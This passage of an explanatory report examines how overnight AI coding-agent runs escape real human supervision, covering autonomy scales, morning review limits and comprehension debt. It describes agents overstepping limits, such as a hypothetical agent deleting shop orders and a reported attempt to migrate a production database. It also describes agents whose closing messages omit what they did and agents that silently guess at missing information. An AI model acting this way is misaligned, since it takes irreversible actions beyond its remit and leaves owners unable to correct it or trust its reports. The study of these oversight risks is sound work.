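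Doubling a single agent's limit from 100 steps to 200 made little difference and sometimes lowered its score. Giving each agent a separate copy of the code mattered more. When the Claude engineer agents shared one folder, they scored 55.5% on the research papers, slightly worse than one agent alone. Planning also mattered. The system passed 34.3% of a library's tests in one run but 8.7% in another, where the manager agent never assigned a file that many of the tests depended on.

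On eight of the libraries, having the manager review each round of work also raised the pass rate, from 55.1% when the engineers checked their own work to 60.2%, but it made the runs 64% longer.

These results support careful planning, isolation and testing for an overnight build. They don't contradict Horthy or Ronacher, because Geng and Neubig's runs lasted about an hour or less, and they measured whether the finished program worked, not how easily anyone could change it months later.

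In Roy's longer record, agents working on two products merged more than 1,094 pull requests over seven weeks, at about 38 cents each. Models from other companies reviewed every change, and the loop paused itself if its quality measures got worse. Roy's regression tests found no change that had broken something that worked before. The result is impressive, but it depends on tests from Roy's own system, and a program can keep working while its code becomes harder to maintain.

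Companies that benefit from heavier use of agents also publish favourable accounts. Anthropic sells the models that Mishra-Sharma recommends running overnight, and the post describes a night without them as "potential progress left on the table".

Osmani's *Human judgment doesn't leave the software* describes a middle course that he calls a "lights-on" software factory. He runs much of his work through parallel agents, but a person still shapes the task, steers some of it, decides what to hand off and approves the result.

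## How a supervised run becomes autonomous in practice

Osmani's "lights-on" factory needs someone present to steer the agents and approve their work. A run started at bedtime can get far less supervision than one started after lunch, even if both have the same owner, stop button and settings, because much of supervision requires someone to be awake.

### Four abilities behind supervision

To supervise an agent, its owner has to know what it is doing, understand the work well enough to judge it, and be able to stop the agent in time and undo what it has done.

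Suppose an agent trying to speed up a slow page in an online shop decides to delete old orders from the database. In the afternoon, the developer might see the command, remember that the accountant needs those orders, and press Escape. If the orders are already gone, the developer can restore the latest backup before many new ones come in.

If an agent runs a command that deletes old orders at 2 a.m., nobody is there to press Escape, and a cap on turns or spending isn't triggered by a deletion. By morning the command is one line among hundreds in the log, and the agent's closing message may mention only that the page now loads faster. Restoring the backup would erase the orders that arrived overnight, and the agent may have spent five hours writing code that assumes the old orders are gone.

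The outcome is different if the agent can only propose changes, like Holloran's workers, whose GitHub account can't merge anything. The agent would then put a script that deletes the orders in a pull request. The developer still wouldn't know until morning, but the orders would be intact. Instead of having to stop the agent or undo its work, the developer could decline to merge the pull request and close it. Whether the developer knows and understands what the agent did would then depend on reading the change before merging it.

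This protection covers only what goes through the pull request. While preparing one, an agent can still run commands, spend money or send data elsewhere if its accounts allow it. Anthropic has logged an internal incident in which an agent attempted to run a migration on a production database, which would have taken effect without anyone merging it. An owner who cancels a leaked token in the morning can't take back data that somebody has already copied with it.

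*Agentic Autonomy Levels* (Osmani, 2026) suggests three questions for judging whether to give a run high autonomy: how quickly the owner will find out that something is wrong, how cleanly they can undo it, and what would prove the work right. In the online shop, an agent with direct access to the database does badly on all three. If the agent opens a pull request instead, the developer can find the mistake the next morning, reject the change with a click, and check the script itself rather than rely on the agent's final message.

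### Questions that nobody answers

In an attended session, the owner doesn't have to spot every doubtful decision, because the agent often stops and asks. In its February study of Claude Code, Anthropic had Claude classify the reasons for these stops, using a sample of 500,000 completed turns. The most common were:

- to offer a choice between approaches (35%)
- to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%)
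- to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%)
- to ask for missing credentials or access (12%)
- to get approval or confirmation before acting (11%)

Of the stops that were not diagnostic, 71% were for something only a person could settle. Claude also asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. It therefore probably asks the most questions on the large jobs that developers most want to finish overnight. Anthropic acknowledges that some of those questions may be unnecessary or badly timed.

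Instructions for overnight runs often forbid the agent to ask questions. yurukusa's checklist, *Running Claude Code Overnight*, recommends adding this rule to CLAUDE.md: "Don't ask questions. Decide and act." Verdent's guide to autoresearch quotes a similar rule from Karpathy's program.md, which forbids the agent to pause and ask whether to continue, because "the human might be asleep".

These rules keep a run from stalling, and they carry little risk in autoresearch because a bad guess soon shows up in the score. But yurukusa's rule applies to any task on the developer's to-do list, where a wrong guess might pass every test.

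A developer can also accidentally prevent Claude from asking questions. When a script runs Claude through Anthropic's software development kit, the script has to show Claude's questions to the user and return the answers. Anthropic warns that Claude can't ask any questions if the developer restricts its tools to a list that omits the one for asking them.

An agent that can't ask about missing information may guess without saying so. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five necessary pieces of information in each of a set of programming and database tasks. One task, for example, was to find the number of "quick pit stops" in a motor racing database, with "quick" left undefined. With all the information, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 69.1% of the programming tasks within three attempts. When it had to notice the gaps and ask a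 simulated colleague about them, it solved 9.4%.

The researchers kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking, so the drop doesn't measure how often a guess ruins an ordinary job. Newer models may also be better at asking. But the agents that failed tended to fill the gaps with confident assumptions and produce plausible, incorrect results, which are harder to notice after an overnight run than a crash.

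Many questions don't come up until the work is under way, so a developer is unlikely to settle them all before going to bed. On the database tasks, Opus 4.6 identified 61% of the gaps when it could explore the data and 11% when it had only the task description. An hour's trial run in the evening, with the developer at hand, would probably reveal more of these questions than an interview about the plan.

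Wrong guesses also become harder to fix over time. *CONTRA* (2026), a paper on clarifying questions, points out that later development may build on an assumption nobody has noticed. In an outer loop this can happen within the hour, because the next agent finds the guess in the code with no record that it was a guess.

However, *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that agents' performance on software tasks often levelled off or fell as they asked more questions. The paper's model, trained to ask only relevant questions that a user could answer, matched GPT-5's results with an average of 3.0 questions per task instead of 5.1.

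An overnight run therefore needs a place to record the few questions that matter, like Holloran's numbered file. *Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea, a tool for handing the problem over, on agents that had run into obstacles only a person could remove. The tool reduced the share of runs that continued until they had used up their budget from about a third to about one in fifteen. The handover notes nearly always named the obstacle but often left out some of what the agent had done or checked. Handing over ended the run in this experiment, but an outer loop could move on to another task and leave the note for the morning.

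### The arithmetic of a morning review

If the agent can only propose changes, most of the supervision moves to the morning, when the owner may not have enough time for it. One of Holloran's November runs opened 36 pull requests, and he merged 33 of them within a few hours. Suppose that careful reading takes 20 minutes per pull request, including the surrounding code:

- 36 pull requests × 20 minutes = 720 minutes, or 12 hours
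- 33 pull requests × 20 minutes = 660 minutes, or 11 hours

If "a few hours" means four, Holloran had about seven minutes for each one he merged.

The 20 minutes are an assumption, and some changes need much less. Holloran's agents also tidy up pull requests from Dependabot, GitHub's tool for updating outside libraries, and he might need only two minutes to check one of those. If 24 of the 36 pull requests took two minutes each and the other 12 took 20, he would need 4 hours and 48 minutes to check them all. Before he looked at a pull request, it had passed its tests and a separate model had reviewed it.

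These numbers show a limit on how much one person can carefully review, not that Holloran was careless. One run can produce more than a person can read carefully in a full day, and his machine starts five runs a day, though most presumably produce far less. At the same rate, a person would need almost 24 hours to review the 71 issues that h0bb3's agents closed in nine hours.

More agents produce more changes, but the developer can't read any faster. Osmani thinks the number of agents a developer can run is limited by how much they can review. Lulla and colleagues found the same concern in an online discussion started by Orosz, where commenters described nightly loops that open more pull requests than a team can review, until tired reviewers become a "rubber stamp". One argued that loops stay in use only where a company already pays someone to review their output, which few developers have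 for a side project. These are opinions, but testers in Anthropic's study of 1,053 people did catch fewer dangerous commands as the number of prompts grew.

A developer can also do most of a morning review without reading any code. The routine yurukusa recommends is to list the latest commits and changed files, run the tests, and review the diff before merging. Everything except the diff review takes a few minutes and can leave the impression that the night went well. Osmani calls accepting an agent's account of its work in place of a review "summary substitution". He recommends that agents supply the evidence a reviewer would normally expect, including the diff, test results, logs and known gaps, though someone still has to read it.

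The owner can instead limit how much the agents produce. An hour of careful reading each morning would cover three pull requests at 20 minutes each. Dex's team stayed well within that when it switched to one small refactoring a night.

### Comprehension debt

A developer who merges code without reading it carefully ends up with a program they only partly understand. Osmani calls the gap between what exists and what the developer understands "comprehension debt", and says it grows faster when a loop runs smoothly. Lulla and colleagues compare it to two problems described by software researcher Margaret-Anne Storey. Cognitive debt is a team's loss of shared understanding of its system. Intent debt consists of unwritten goals and reasons that people and agents need in order to change the system safely.

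Comprehension debt makes later supervision harder, even during the day. A developer who no longer knows how the login code works can't easily tell whether a change to it is safe. They can spend longer on the review, or they can approve the change on trust and add to the debt. They may also write vaguer instructions, so the agent has to guess more. HumanLayer's team reached this point after three months, when Horthy had to search for a fault in code he had stopped reading.

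Developers can lose track of code in attended sessions too, and anyone who takes over a colleague's project starts with a similar gap in understanding. In an overnight run, the developer also misses what they would have learned by watching, such as which approaches the agent tried and why it abandoned them. They can recover some of this from logs and commit messages, but that takes more reading.

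Osmani warns of a related habit, "cognitive surrender", in which developers stop forming an opinion and accept whatever the loop gives them. He argues that two people can build the same loop and get opposite results, depending on whether they use it to speed up work they understand or to avoid understanding the work. This is plausible, but the evidence so far is anecdotal. Lulla and colleagues found no systematic evidence on the costs or benefits of loops in the practitioner sources they reviewed, and call for research into how loops affect developers' understanding of their software.

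### Jobs that nobody needs any more

A recurring job can continue after its owner has stopped thinking about it. Lulla and colleagues counted 6,290 runs of an issue-sorting workflow in xpk, an open-source project. The agent apparently had no work to do in any of them. At one run an hour, those runs would take more than eight months.

The maintainers may have remembered the workflow and seen no reason to remove it, since it did no harm. Either way, the case shows how long a job can run without doing anything useful. GitHub, like Anthropic's cloud service, can mark such runs as successful, so an owner who checks only for failures may not notice.

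If a workflow change or a new issue gives an idle job like this something to do, an agent may start following instructions written months earlier, with whatever access the job still has. The project and the model may have changed since then. Osmani lists outdated prompts and unnoticed token spending among the risks of recurring work.

In 12 of the 217 repositories with confirmed loops, somebody had turned the loop off by manually disabling every workflow that Lulla and colleagues identified as starting it. In another repository, the loop ran until its workflow broke. The study didn't measure whether anyone read the output of the remaining loops, so they may still have been useful.

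The seven-day limit on Claude Code's `/loop` guards against this problem because the owner has to renew the job to keep it. Anthropic's cloud tasks and many cron jobs continue until somebody stops them. An owner can get a similar safeguard by giving every job an end date and deciding on that date whether anyone still needs it.

### Do experienced users supervise less?

Anthropic's February study supports a more favourable view of hands-off work. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. But more experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about 10 sessions.

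Anthropic concludes that experienced users supervise differently and haven't necessarily stopped supervising. Beginners approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, good oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", and requiring a person to approve every action would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

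At Anthropic, Claude Code's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents on its public API, the service through which other companies' software uses Claude. About 80% of the actions appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, 73% to involve a person in some way, and 0.8% to be irreversible.

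The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, read the figures less favourably and stressed that experienced users don't intervene much more often. They still leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted. Anthropic also notes that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, and that some of the rise in automatic approval may come from people changing a default they disliked. Anthropic made auto mode the default on most plans in August, so automatic approval is now a weak indicator of a user's experience.

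The larger problem for overnight runs is that the study of Claude Code covered only interactive sessions. An experienced user who goes to bed can leave automatic approval on but can't interrupt the agent while asleep, and interrupting is how experienced users made up for the reduced supervision.

If an experienced user had watched a run like h0bb3's, with about 96 attempts at an issue, a 9% interruption rate would have meant roughly nine interruptions, counting each attempt as a turn. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions (about three of the nine) supplied missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% (one or two) happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Hellström's agent was stuck for more than six hours with nobody there to notice. The number of interruptions could be higher than nine, because h0bb3's attempts were much longer than a typical turn.

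The finding that most actions are reversible doesn't apply well to overnight runs either. At a rate of 0.8%, a night with 1,000 actions would include eight irreversible ones. But the API figures cover all kinds of software, including programs that email customers, and Anthropic couldn't always distinguish real actions from simulated ones. For a coding agent, the average matters less than whether it is confined to a Git branch or has a production password.

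A reversible action also stays in effect until somebody notices and reverses it, and the repair can become harder by morning, as in the online shop.

The 73% figure also does not show that a person was watching. Anthropic treats it as an upper bound because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. The share was 67% for complex tasks and 87% for the simplest ones.

Anthropic's standard is whether the owner is in a position to intervene. A sleeping owner can't intervene in anything that takes effect immediately. If the agent can only propose changes, the owner can still intervene in the morning, provided there aren't more proposals than they can read.

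### Where these runs fall on autonomy scales

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. They treat it as a choice separate from the agent's capability, and name five levels after the user's role:

1. Operator: the user directs the work and the agent helps on request.
2. Collaborator: the user and the agent plan and work together, and the user can take over at any time.
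3. Consultant: the agent leads and asks the user for advice and preferences.
4. Approver: the agent involves the user only when it needs a sign-off or meets an obstacle it can't resolve.
5. Observer: the user can read logs and use an emergency off-switch, but has no other influence.

An attended Claude Code session is usually at level 2 or 3. A session left open overnight in Manual mode is at level 4, but the approver is asleep. If the developer switches to bypass mode and tells the agent to decide for itself, the run is at level 5 for the rest of the night. Feng and colleagues describe level 5 agents as trying one solution after another when they meet an obstacle, or changing their approach to avoid it. Yurukusa's rule requires the same behavior. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but that a closed environment such as a sandbox can justify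 it.

Holloran's system combines features of levels 4 and 5. His agents work through the night without him, as at level 5, but they need his approval to merge and leave him the decisions reserved for him, as at level 4. Feng and colleagues ask how designers of level 4 agents can prevent "meaningless rubber stamping". An owner who merged every pull request unread would nominally still have a level 4 system, but would have little more influence over the code than an observer.

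Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, assess the software that controls an agent without running it. They rate five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy. Two concern the agent's possible impact, and the other three concern oversight. The scale was made for AutoGen, a framework for building agents, but it can be applied roughly to two of the set-ups described earlier:

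| Attribute | One-line loop in bypass mode on the owner's laptop | Holloran's system |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Higher: the agent can run any code | Higher: the agents can run any code |
| Environment | Higher: the internet and the owner's files | Higher: the internet and a dedicated Mac mini |
| Orchestration | Higher: the loop has no end | Middle: each run works through a queue, though review rounds may have no limit |
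| Human in the loop | Higher: the agent never consults the owner | Higher during a run, but only Holloran can merge |
| Observability | Middle: logs and commits | Lower: each pull request explains the checks and skipped findings |

The two set-ups get the same rating for actions and environment, although a mistake on the laptop could destroy far more of what its owner cares about. Approval that comes after a run also doesn't fit the scale well. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge that it is similarly hard to say whether a single approval late in a task matters more or less than approval of every mouse click. When three of them rated ten applications, they agreed fairly well overall but much less about actions.

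Neither scale measures how closely anyone is watching. The one-line loop gets the same rating whether its owner is reading the output at noon or asleep at 3 a.m. A nominally supervised run can therefore become autonomous in practice, with no change to its code or settings, when its owner goes to bed or stops reading the pull requests. Developers rarely record even the level of autonomy they intended. Lulla and colleagues looked for declared autonomy levels in 256 repositories and found none.
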